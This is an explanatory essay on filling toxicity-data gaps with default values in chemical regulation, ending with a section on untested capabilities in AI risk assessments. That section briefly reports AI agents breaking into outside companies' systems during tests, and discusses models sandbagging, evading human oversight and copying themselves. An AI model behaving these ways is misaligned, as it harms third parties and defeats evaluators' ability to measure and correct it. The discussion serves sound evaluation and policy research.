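People and wildlife usually encounter many chemicals at once, so an assessor may have to estimate several missing toxicity values to calculate the risk from one mixture. Kienzler, Bopp and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Application of new statistical distribution approaches for environmental mixture risk assessment*, using pollution measurements from rivers in Malta, Sweden, France and Cyprus. They divided each chemical's concentration by the concentration thought harmless to aquatic life and added up the results. A total above 1 signals a possible risk.

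Between two and five of the chemicals at each site had no toxicity data. For these, Kienzler and colleagues used a wildlife version of the threshold of toxicological concern. Their threshold was 16 nanograms per liter, the level below which only 5 percent of the harmless concentrations of tested chemicals fell.

The totals for Sweden and Malta were 0.37 and 0.85, below the warning level even with the surrogate values included. The total was 9.2 in France and 203 in Cyprus, and surrogates supplied 81 and 95 percent of it. In Cyprus a single untested chemical, methylbenzotriazole, accounted for 93 percent. Without any surrogates, the totals would have been

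France: 9.2 × 0.19 ≈ 1.7

Cyprus: 203 × 0.05 ≈ 10

Both rivers would still have exceeded 1, so the surrogates greatly enlarged the apparent risk but did not create the warning.

The two cleaner rivers contained between 150 and 310 nanograms per liter of all the measured chemicals combined. If every chemical had needed the surrogate of 16, the risk totals would have been about 9 to 19, and both rivers would have looked dangerous. Kienzler and colleagues concluded that surrogates are workable for one to three chemicals in a mixture. With more than three, the total always indicates a risk, so it no longer helps distinguish a clean river from a polluted one.

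The trouble comes from adding up values that are each meant to be cautious. Most untested chemicals are less toxic than the surrogate, so every additional one tends to exaggerate the total further. At the same time, each has about a 5 percent chance of being more toxic than its surrogate. With ten untested chemicals, the chance that at least one is more toxic is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

if the chances are independent. Expected contributions, like those calculated earlier for C and D, can be added up without this built-in exaggeration, but an assessor needs the whole distribution to work them out and not just its 5th percentile.

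## How cautious the default should be and who must fill the gap

An assessor who fills a data gap with a default value has to decide how cautious that value should be, and someone has to pay for the tests that would replace it. A company has more reason to test its chemical when regulators assume that untested chemicals are dangerous.

### What each level of caution decides

Suppose the factory from the earlier sections has switched to the untested solvent, and its 200,000 neighbors now take in 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. An $8 million filter would keep the solvent out of the air, and the official deciding whether to require it counts each cancer as a $10 million loss. If the solvent causes cancer, it would cause an average of 2.8 cancers among the neighbors under the potency distribution in the worked example, a loss of about $28 million.

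| | Solvent does not cause cancer | Solvent causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0 | $28 million (a miss) |
| Filter | $8 million (a false alarm) | $8 million |

The filter is worth requiring when the chance that the solvent causes cancer, multiplied by $28 million, exceeds $8 million. The preferred choice therefore flips at

8 ÷ 28 ≈ 29 percent

The National Toxicology Program's two rates fall on either side of this point. At 21 percent, the rate for chemicals chosen mostly for exposure or production, the expected loss without a filter is about $6 million, and the filter isn't worth its price. At 52 percent, the rate for all chemicals, the expected loss is about $15 million, and the filter is worth requiring. If the official counted each cancer as a $15 million loss, the filter would be worth requiring above 19 percent, and therefore at both rates.

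The results below are for an official who uses a single figure from the distribution. A lognormal distribution has no maximum, so the worst case here is the potency that only one untested chemical in a thousand exceeds.

| Default | Predicted loss if 21% cause cancer | Filter? | Predicted loss if 52% cause cancer | Filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | No | $0 | No |
| Mean | $6 million | No | $15 million | Yes |
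| 95th percentile | $10 million | Yes | $40 million | Yes |
| Worst case | $780 million | Yes | $1.6 billion | Yes |

The official would refuse even a $1,000 filter if the default were zero, and would require a $700 million filter if the default were the worst case. Neither decision would change if one in two such chemicals caused cancer rather than one in five. At this price, the decision changes with the evidence only if the default is the mean.

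At 52 percent, the 95th percentile is 2.7 times the mean, so an official who uses it acts as though each cancer cost $27 million instead of $10 million. At 21 percent, the implied cost is about $17 million. An agency may have good reason to give cancers extra weight, since the neighbors bear the risk and the factory saves the money. But a percentile gives cancers a different weight in each group of chemicals, and nobody chose those weights. Using the mean with an openly stated weight would be easier to defend, although the mean depends on the tail of the distribution, which nobody has measured well.

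### Typical values and cautious ones

The 1994 committee split over this choice. Finkel's appendix argued that a default should be both scientifically plausible and cautious. Other members replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to giving officials a single number. If scientists saw a probability p of almost no risk and a probability 1 − p of a high risk X, these members wanted officials to see both possibilities, not only the average, (1 − p)X. They pointed out that someone leaving for the airport would rather hear that the drive takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of a 10 to 30 minute delay, than get one figure.

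James Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, thought each side was right about a different kind of decision. When an agency's staff make many similar decisions, legislators or senior officials can reasonably fix a cautious assumption and make it hard to set aside. For other analyses, he wanted the best available estimate, which any relevant data could shift. By this reasoning, a cut-off for sorting thousands of chemicals can be cautious, but a potency estimate that an official will add to others when assessing a waste site should be central.

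EFSA now makes a similar distinction in its guidance of October 2026, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues' *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, which describes default values as typical and uncertainty factors as tending to be cautious. The default weight of an adult stays at 70 kilograms, although the surveys behind it give a mean of about 76 for adults under 65. EFSA replaced its deliberately low default of 5 kilograms for all infants with separate figures for younger and older ones. It kept the usual combined uncertainty factor of 100 because regulators around the world use it, but recommended that an international group examine its basis. Assessors may depart from any of these values if they explain why.

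A default for body weight was easy to set because EFSA had measurements of more than 40,000 adults under 65. Nobody has a comparable sample of untested chemicals.

### A ranking with unknowns at both extremes

Missing a hazard can kill many people. In Korea, disinfectants that people added to their humidifiers had killed 1,337 people and harmed thousands more, according to government figures from 2018. In *Priority Setting for Management of Hazardous Biocides in Korea*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2020) ranked 118 biocides (chemicals that kill or repel pests and germs) by multiplying an exposure score by a toxicity score.

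Many of the biocides had the label "not classified" for some kinds of harm. The label covers both chemicals that tested negative and chemicals with too little data to judge. Choi and colleagues gave every unclassified harm the lowest score, which they set at 0.5 instead of 0 so that a dangerous chemical would not drop off the list. They then gave these harms the highest score and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order had not changed.

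| Unclassified harms changed to the maximum | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Cancer, mutation and reproductive harm | 0.785 |
| Other harms | 0.737 |
| All harms, among the top 30 ranks | 0.608 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that the ranking was not very sensitive to the unknowns. It seems more sensitive than that at the top of the list, where officials would look first for chemicals to act on.

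The change can be enormous for a single chemical. Deltamethrin, the insecticide that came first, had an exposure score of 9.09 and a total of 74.6 out of 100. Suppose that another biocide has the same exposure score and is unclassified for every harm. Its total under Choi and colleagues' formula is

all unknowns at the minimum: 9.09 × 0.5 ≈ 5

cancer, mutation and reproductive harm at the maximum: 9.09 × 7.85 ≈ 71

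A score of 71 would rank it second among the published scores. Five more biocides had no toxicity information in any of the databases, and Choi and colleagues left them out of the ranking.

### The case for assuming no effect

A scientist who suspects that a chemical causes cancer starts by assuming that it does not (the null hypothesis) and drops that assumption only when the evidence contradicts it. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses EPA of doing the opposite by letting a few weak positive results outweigh many negative ones. EPA's estimates also can't be proved wrong, because an upper limit on risk is compatible with any smaller risk, including zero. A default potency for untested chemicals is even more open to this criticism, since those chemicals may have no positive results at all.

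False alarms also cost money. The Cato essay cites an estimate by government scientists that dioxin regulations had cost $100 billion, although EPA had never finished its assessment of dioxin. Such spending leaves people poorer, and poorer people die younger. According to the essay, economists disagree about whether it takes $5 million or $50 million of regulatory cost to cause one early death. At $5 million per death, the $8 million filter would cause 1.6 deaths. It would prevent an average of 0.6 cancers if 21 percent of untested chemicals are carcinogens, and 1.5 if 52 percent are.

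Suspicion can also mislead researchers. When government scientists found more cases of spina bifida, a birth defect, around waste sites, they looked for environmental causes. A lack of the vitamin folate turned out to be a major cause, though according to the essay, the search for a pollutant may not have delayed this discovery.

The objection is especially strong when an untested chemical would replace a known hazard. In the earlier example, the factory's old solvent caused two cancers. At the 95th percentile, the untested substitute would cause four, so an official who uses that default keeps the old solvent. Yet even if 52 percent of untested chemicals cause cancer, the chance that this one is worse than the old solvent is only

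0.52 × 16% ≈ 8 percent

because only 16 percent of the carcinogens in the distribution are potent enough. The official would be protecting the neighbors from a solvent that is 92 percent likely to be safer than the one they breathe now.

### Replies to the no-effect case

A scientist keeps the null hypothesis of no effect when a test finds nothing, but an untested chemical hasn't passed any test. Counting it as zero in a sum of risks is an assumption about its potency, as any other value would be. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that null hypothesis testing is a poor model for risk assessment, because regulators mostly need something other than the probability of the data if there were no effect. His argument removes one reason for treating zero as the scientific starting point, but it doesn't support deliberately cautious defaults, since he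 was defending risk assessment free of value judgments.

A stated estimate can also include the possibility of no harm. The distribution used here assigns a 48 or 79 percent probability to a potency of exactly zero. Someone who believes that nearly all environmental chemicals are harmless can argue for 95 percent and present evidence. At 95 percent, the expected loss without the filter would be $1.4 million, and the official wouldn't require the filter.

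The argument about cost belongs in the decision table, where it can change the result. If every $5 million spent causes one early death, the filter would cause more deaths than it prevents cancers, whichever rate of carcinogens is right. If it takes $50 million to cause one, the filter would cause 0.16 deaths, fewer than the cancers it prevents at either rate. Silently counting the hazard as zero hides this disagreement, because the calculation then shows no benefit to weigh against the cost.

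The substitution example is a good argument against using the 95th percentile when comparing chemicals. Using the mean, the official would estimate 1.5 cancers from the substitute, fewer than the old solvent's two, and would allow the switch. But the comparison is fair only if both estimates are equally cautious. EPA's estimate for a tested solvent is usually an upper bound, so the official would first have to convert it to a central estimate, and the old solvent might then be the better choice.

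Together, the objections rule out a worst-case default and give good reason to prefer the mean to a high percentile, but they do not support tacitly counting untested hazards as zero risk.

### Why a default of zero rewards not testing

Wendy Wagner, a law professor who had worked as a lawyer for EPA, has argued since the 1990s that US law makes ignorance profitable. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, builds on three reasons that another legal scholar, Mary Lyndon, gave for why companies avoid studying long-term harm:

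- Tests are expensive and seldom settle the question.
- Customers can't check a company's claims about safety, so good results bring in little extra business.
- A bad result does lasting damage, while a good one covers only a few kinds of harm in one kind of animal.

Liability law can also discourage manufacturers from testing their products. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) explains that people who sue a manufacturer over a delayed illness must show that its product caused the illness, which they usually can't do if nobody has studied the product. A manufacturer that does study it may produce evidence against itself, and even an exemplary testing program gives it no reliable protection from lawsuits.

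In 1980, when many women fell ill with toxic shock syndrome, the Centers for Disease Control asked tampon makers for their safety research and received almost none. The agency ran its own study and within three or four weeks identified the cause, a bacterium that thrived with tampon use, so the information was evidently not hard to get once someone looked for it. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints over the previous five years but had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection.

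Companies don't always benefit from leaving a product untested. Merrell Dow did little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and early juries held the lack of tests against the company. Later research found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. Good studies done in advance might have saved the company a great deal of money.

The Cato essay approvingly quotes Wagner's point that regulating only what has been studied discourages study, so people can agree on this even if they disagree about how dangerous chemicals are.

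An invented example shows how the default changes a company's choice. A chemical is worth $20 million in future profits, a test costs $1 million, and there is a 21 percent chance that the result will end sales. If the company tests, it can expect

0.79 × 20 − 1 = $14.8 million

Under a default of zero, the company keeps the full $20 million if it doesn't test, so testing would cost it $5.2 million on average. If the law forbids selling an untested chemical, the company earns nothing without the test, so it has a strong incentive to run it.

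### When a cautious default drives products out

A ban on untested chemicals also removes some that are probably harmless. In the same example, testing is worthwhile only if the chemical's future profits exceed

1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ $1.3 million

A company would withdraw anything less profitable, even though 79 percent of such chemicals would have passed. This would most affect products with small markets, including some that most customers could not easily replace.

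The threshold rises if the agency is reluctant to accept good news. Suppose that it lets only one favorable result in four replace the default. Then the chemical must be worth more than

1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.79) ≈ $5.1 million

The 1994 committee members who answered Finkel feared that making caution the test for replacing a default would discourage research and keep risk estimates at their starting level. Their example was formaldehyde. For exposure to 1 part per million, EPA's default method gave an upper bound on cancer risk of 0.016. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the tissue in rats lowered this to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, about a fiftieth of the original. No company would pay for such studies if the agency were going to keep the first number.

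When the default is set at the mean hazard, companies that privately think their chemicals are safer than average gain by testing them, and the others do better not to test. The chemicals that remain untested are more hazardous than average, so the agency should raise its default for them, which gives companies with the safer of these chemicals a reason to test. This works only to the extent that companies know something about their own products and can afford the tests.

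California's Proposition 65 is a rule of this kind. Since 1988, it has required businesses to warn people they expose to chemicals on a state list of known carcinogens and reproductive toxins, unless the business can show that the exposure is below a defined level of risk. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, counts this among five US examples of a "penalty default", a rule that leaves a company worse off if the information is missing.

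Roe (2002), in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy*, reports that California set exposure levels for 282 chemicals in less than five years, on a budget of about $5 million a year. EPA was spending about $81 million a year on chemical risk assessment and, by his estimate, produced at most a tenth as many standards. Industry cooperated because it had no easy defense without an exposure level, and no company had challenged any of the 282 in court. From 1988 to 1997, industrial air emissions of the listed chemicals fell by about 85 percent in California and 50 percent in the rest of the country. Roe was the principal author of the California law, but he examined other explanations for this difference. Emissions of unlisted chemicals fell no faster in California than elsewhere, so the state's other policies are unlikely to explain it.

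These results don't show that the law produced new toxicity tests. Roe notes that most of the science behind the 282 levels came from EPA files. California showed that a penalty can quickly turn existing data into numerical levels, but the warning rule covers only chemicals already known to be harmful, so an untested one still needs no warning.

### What the law does if nobody tests

Chemical laws differ most clearly in what happens to a product when nobody supplies data on it.

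| Law | New chemical without toxicity data | Chemical already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 to 2016 | Company could start production after 90 days unless EPA acted | Stayed on sale |
| The same act since 2016 | EPA must reach a decision first, and restrict the chemical if it knows too little | Stays on sale until EPA evaluates and restricts it |
| EU's REACH regulation, since 2007 | No sale of 1 tonne a year or more without registration | Same rule, after deadlines that ended in 2018 |

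The 1976 act declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals. In practice, EPA could usually require tests only after it had evidence that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. In about three decades, the agency required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals, while some 75,000 others remained effectively unrestricted.

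Applegate and Baer observe that laws requiring a license before sale, such as those for pesticides and drugs, have produced far more data than regulation that acts after products are on sale. But licensing still left some gaps, as the 1984 sample of pesticide ingredients showed.

Since the 2016 amendment, EPA has had to review a new chemical and decide whether it presents an unreasonable risk before anyone may manufacture it. The company still doesn't have to run a standard set of toxicity tests. EPA often estimates toxicity from similar chemicals, using methods like those in the previous section, so its decision can be based on a prediction. The amendment also let EPA order tests without first writing a regulation, and it set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already in use.

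Requiring regulators to make a decision can create a backlog. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals. Delays keep new chemicals off the market while existing ones stay on it, even when the new ones are safer. In June, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reported that EPA had adopted a faster approach to its long-delayed reviews of existing chemicals, and that a watchdog group feared it would cut corners on safety.

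Applegate's *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* describes the European law as a deliberate reversal of many choices in the 1976 act. Under the European rule of "no data, no market", a company must register a chemical before making or importing a tonne or more in a year, and must supply more data for larger amounts. A company that delays therefore loses sales, whereas under the old US law it lost nothing by delaying.

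The rule gives companies a strong reason to submit a file but a weaker one to submit a good file. A company can fill gaps with read-across or other arguments for skipping a test, and regulators examine only some files in detail. The law at first required the European Chemicals Agency to check at least 5 percent of files. After complaints about missing information, the EU raised the minimum to 20 percent in 2020. In 2019, a year after the last main registration deadline, the European Environment Agency still considered few chemicals well characterized, though its count included some chemicals below the one-tonne limit.

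Regulators can also be slow to act on the data they receive. Three years passed between the EU's restriction of bisphenol A in receipts and its listing of bisphenol S. "No data, no market" improves on the old US rule because companies can't sell a chemical without submitting data, but regulators still have to review what companies submit.

### EPA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, EPA published the default values it uses to review new chemicals (EPA, 2025). They cover releases to the environment and worker exposure, but not toxicity. For example, if a company doesn't say what containers it will ship a chemical in, or how much residue stays in its equipment before cleaning, EPA assumes a value. Anyone can now read and dispute these assumptions, and EPA has invited industry to send better data.

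This does what the Research Council asked for on exposure but leaves the gap for toxicity unfilled. The invitation is also likely to attract one-sided data, because companies have a reason to submit data if their equipment retains less residue than EPA assumes, but not if it retains more.

A larger change concerns the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), EPA's database of toxicity values. In February 2026 the chemical industry's American Chemistry Council called for eliminating IRIS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). On April 27, EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, issued a memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), which says the offices that write regulations are best placed to decide how to conduct and use risk assessments.

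The news organization ProPublica, which obtained the memo, reported that Fotouhi directed EPA offices to review the IRIS assessments they had used and cautioned against using them in future regulations. The memo did not ban their use outright. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised state and tribal programs to decide whether to keep standards based on IRIS values or develop their own.

The dispute is partly about how cautious a toxicity value should be. *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) reports that EPA's memo cites complaints that IRIS values are conservative and so inflate risks. In *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (Environmental Protection Network, 2026), former agency officials replied that the memo would effectively end EPA's central source of independent assessments.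 EPA rejected the criticism. *'FAKE NEWS': EPA Sets the Record Straight* (O'Neil, 2026) reported that the old assessments would stay public, with a disclaimer that they may not suit every purpose.

If an IRIS value is too cautious, an office can replace it with a central estimate and explain the change. But if the office drops the value without replacing it, a chemical that researchers have tested for years will count the same as one that nobody has studied. The offices will have to replace these values without the research office that EPA decided to close.

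In *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, Mulkey (2026) reported in August that EPA had left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data, after publishing them for more than two decades. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists had used the estimates to map 23 plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen, and raise the cancer risk nearby. EPA still publishes the amounts of pollution, but residents who want to know their cancer risk from it now have to find a potency figure and do the calculation themselves.

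## Whether AI risk assessments treat untested capabilities as absent

AI developers check each model against capability thresholds, which an untested capability never triggers. They rarely add up risks as officials do at a waste site, so an untested capability seldom enters their assessments as a literal zero. Gaps in testing remain in 2026, but developers now disclose some of them.

### Capabilities missing from the list

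An auditor looking for gaps can start with the risk lists that developers and regulators have published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses three areas of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's list is in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's is in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) names four risks that all signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must assess.

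| Document | Risks it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research; chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; harmful manipulation |

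Harmful manipulation, changing people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion or deception, is on only two of the lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for users, such as a ban on political campaigning. OpenAI did not claim that its models were incapable of manipulating people, but no result on persuasion, however alarming, can now trigger the framework's safeguards. As signatories of the EU code, OpenAI and Anthropic must still assess manipulation for European regulators, so a capability missing from a company's own list may still be tested.

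Anthropic rates each area separately, so leaving one out does not change the ratings of the others. But its misalignment rating depends on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. A critic who thinks of another way can dispute that claim directly.

Anthropic had to narrow the wording of an earlier document, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it. The company added that some passages dealt only with risks from failures like those it had already found in the model, "not all future alignment risks". Before the correction, readers could easily have applied Anthropic's conclusions to kinds of failure that nobody had looked for.

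Few AI companies commit to looking for risks they haven't already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk identification was 16 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, and companies tended to concentrate on categories chosen in advance.

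A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. But the scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The ratings also date from December 2025, before Anthropic made its claim about threat modeling in the August report.

California law gives companies some reason to keep their lists short, because a developer cannot violate a commitment it never made. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

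### Capabilities listed without a working test

OpenAI's framework has a second list, of five "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to studying how these could cause severe harm and how to measure them, but sets no thresholds for them. One of its conditions for moving a capability to the main list is that the capability is measurable. This is reasonable, because a threshold is useless without a measurement, but it also means that the framework requires no safeguards against a capability that nobody knows how to test, much as a chemical with inadequate data gets no slope factor. OpenAI publishes the condition, so outsiders can at least dispute it.

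Ordinary benchmarks do little to fill these gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) searched six widely known benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, for 13 capabilities and 9 behavioral tendencies from the EU code. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, supplied 59 percent of the questions, and a benchmark on social bias supplied 30 percent. An AI model categorized the questions, and the researchers checked its results against human experts' labels for a sample of 597.

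On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. That leaves

100 − 61.6 − 31.2 = 7.2 percent

for the other 20 categories. Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

The zeros apply only to those six benchmarks, not to all the testing developers do. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Developers also have separate tests for AI research skills. The study is better evidence against treating general benchmark scores as proof of safety, because a model could have all three capabilities those benchmarks miss without its scores showing it.

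Tests also stop registering further improvement once models reach the top score. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

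Developers then have to rely on other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey weak because it was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

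That is the same mistake as at the waste site, made in a questionnaire. Suppose 15 people say that a model could not do their work and a sixteenth leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" gives 0 of 16, when the truth could be 1 of 16, or about 6 percent. An assessor looking for any sign that the model can replace a researcher could then miss the only one.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. The reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low, but they relied instead on METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A lack of reports is also a kind of missing data. It deserves some weight here because the model was widely used and people would probably have noticed, but it would be weak evidence about a model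 that only a developer's staff can use.

For its next review, METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer can therefore rate the present danger correctly even if it is wrong about whether its model has crossed the threshold.

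### Models that changed after the tests

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment only when a new model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model met this condition if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods, or if it had six months of further training and better elicitation. A model that met neither threshold needed no more testing under the policy.

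Suppose that each new version increases effective compute by half. Compared with the last model fully assessed, the third new version has

1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times

as much, and needs no assessment. The fourth has 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times as much, and does. Because Anthropic compared each version with the last one it had assessed, rather than with the version just before, many small steps could not add up to a large untested change. The rule was an explicit default: Anthropic assumed that a modest increase brings no new danger, and wrote the assumption down. It fails if a dangerous capability appears suddenly. In August 2026 Anthropic listed among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

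OpenAI's framework applies to minor updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. When the company released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Readers had to infer the model's dangers from reports on other models.

Anthropic now assesses its models together at intervals. The August report covers the period up to July 15 and includes an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than the best publicly released model. It does not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later. The report gives its cutoff date, but people may keep quoting its rating of "low" after the models have changed. The EU code generally requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which limits how old an assessment can get.

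Internal models were once an even larger gap, because developers tied most assessments to public releases. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judges that repeated assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model on its release. METR had already piloted this approach, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

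### Capabilities that need tools or other agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent may do things that the model cannot do in a question-and-answer test, and many agents together may do things that one cannot. The EU code's lists, as Prandi and colleagues summarize them, include tool use and the tendency to collude with other AI systems. Under the code, evaluators should also give a model tools and supporting software equivalent to those it will have in use. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for testing with the best supporting software available, and covers significant agents that only its staff use.

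Developers publish much less about agents than about the underlying models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, documents 30 widely used agents. The researchers found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Agent developers often buy the model from another company and may be relying on tests that company ran without the agent's tools.

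A developer can run tests without publishing them. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, along with 183 later evaluations. The developers' own reporting on harms such as bias was sparse and often superficial, and on some subjects it had declined. Outside evaluators covered several of these harms more thoroughly. The researchers also interviewed developers about their practices, since a test missing from a report may have been run but not written up. The study covered social harms rather than catastrophic ones, but readers of any model report face the same ambiguity.

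In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, which raised the question of whether developers had tested their models under realistic conditions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI inferred from the incidents that published evaluations may not have represented the settings where the models were actually used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said that models used inside AI companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing and ran without some safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents but did not connect it to a particular one.

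### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

The complaint about AI closest to the National Research Council's complaint about chemicals appears in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In the paper's account of capability evaluations, evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks to represent the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes precautions, but if it fails, the developer implicitly assumes that the model is "unlikely to have dangerous capabilities, and therefore will be safe to deploy".

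This conclusion depends on three further assumptions:

1. *The evaluators have thought of every important threat.* A model cannot fail a test for a danger that nobody imagined.
2. *Anything that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy.* Suppose that evaluators test whether a model can write software that breaks into a network. The model fails, but it could have talked an employee into giving it a password.
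3. *The evaluators brought out what the model can do.* They may have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

All three have to hold for the tests to catch a dangerous capability. If each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the tests will catch it

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 percent

of the time and miss it in about one case out of four. The numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator can be fairly confident in every step and still have a weak overall result.

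Barnett and Thiergart thought these assumptions could perhaps be justified for people misusing a model. Evaluators who work with good experts may know as much about weapons or hacking as most attackers, and can give themselves better access to the model than the public has. Attackers with a government's resources would be harder to match. Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify the second and third assumptions for a model acting on its own, since it might find ways to cause harm that no human would think of.

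They listed seven more assumptions behind predictions about future models. Developers hope to catch an early sign of danger and stop in time, which works only if the sign appears far enough in advance. Suppose a warning sign appears when effective compute reaches 1.2 times its level at the last test, and the dangerous capability appears at 3.6 times. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase will discover both at once.

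They proposed requiring developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, though they accepted that some details might have to stay secret to avoid giving attackers ideas. They still wanted evaluations to continue, because a test can reveal a danger even though a clean result proves little. If a developer could not justify its assumptions, they wanted regulators to halt development.

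That last step goes beyond what the National Research Council asked of EPA. The Council wanted EPA to replace an unstated assumption of zero risk with an estimate, but Barnett and Thiergart would accept no substitute for the missing evidence. Their rule is rather like Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, except that a chemical company can at least pay for the required tests. By Barnett and Thiergart's own account, nobody yet knew how to justify full elicitation for autonomous models, so their rule would have stopped the most advanced work until somebody worked out how. People who expect a catastrophe may accept that halt, but those who think the danger is small would call the rule a worst-case default.

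Developers have since adopted part of the proposal voluntarily. Anthropic came close to stating the first assumption in the claim about threat modeling in its August report, and it has let outsiders review its arguments. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) put fixed tests under the heading "Measuring known risks" and treated monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate ways to learn about a model's behavior. OpenAI also explained where each approach falls short.

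Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that companies' safety claims were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She added in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that no company publicly made claims that adequately covered all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wanted companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions.

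### METR's review of the misalignment rating

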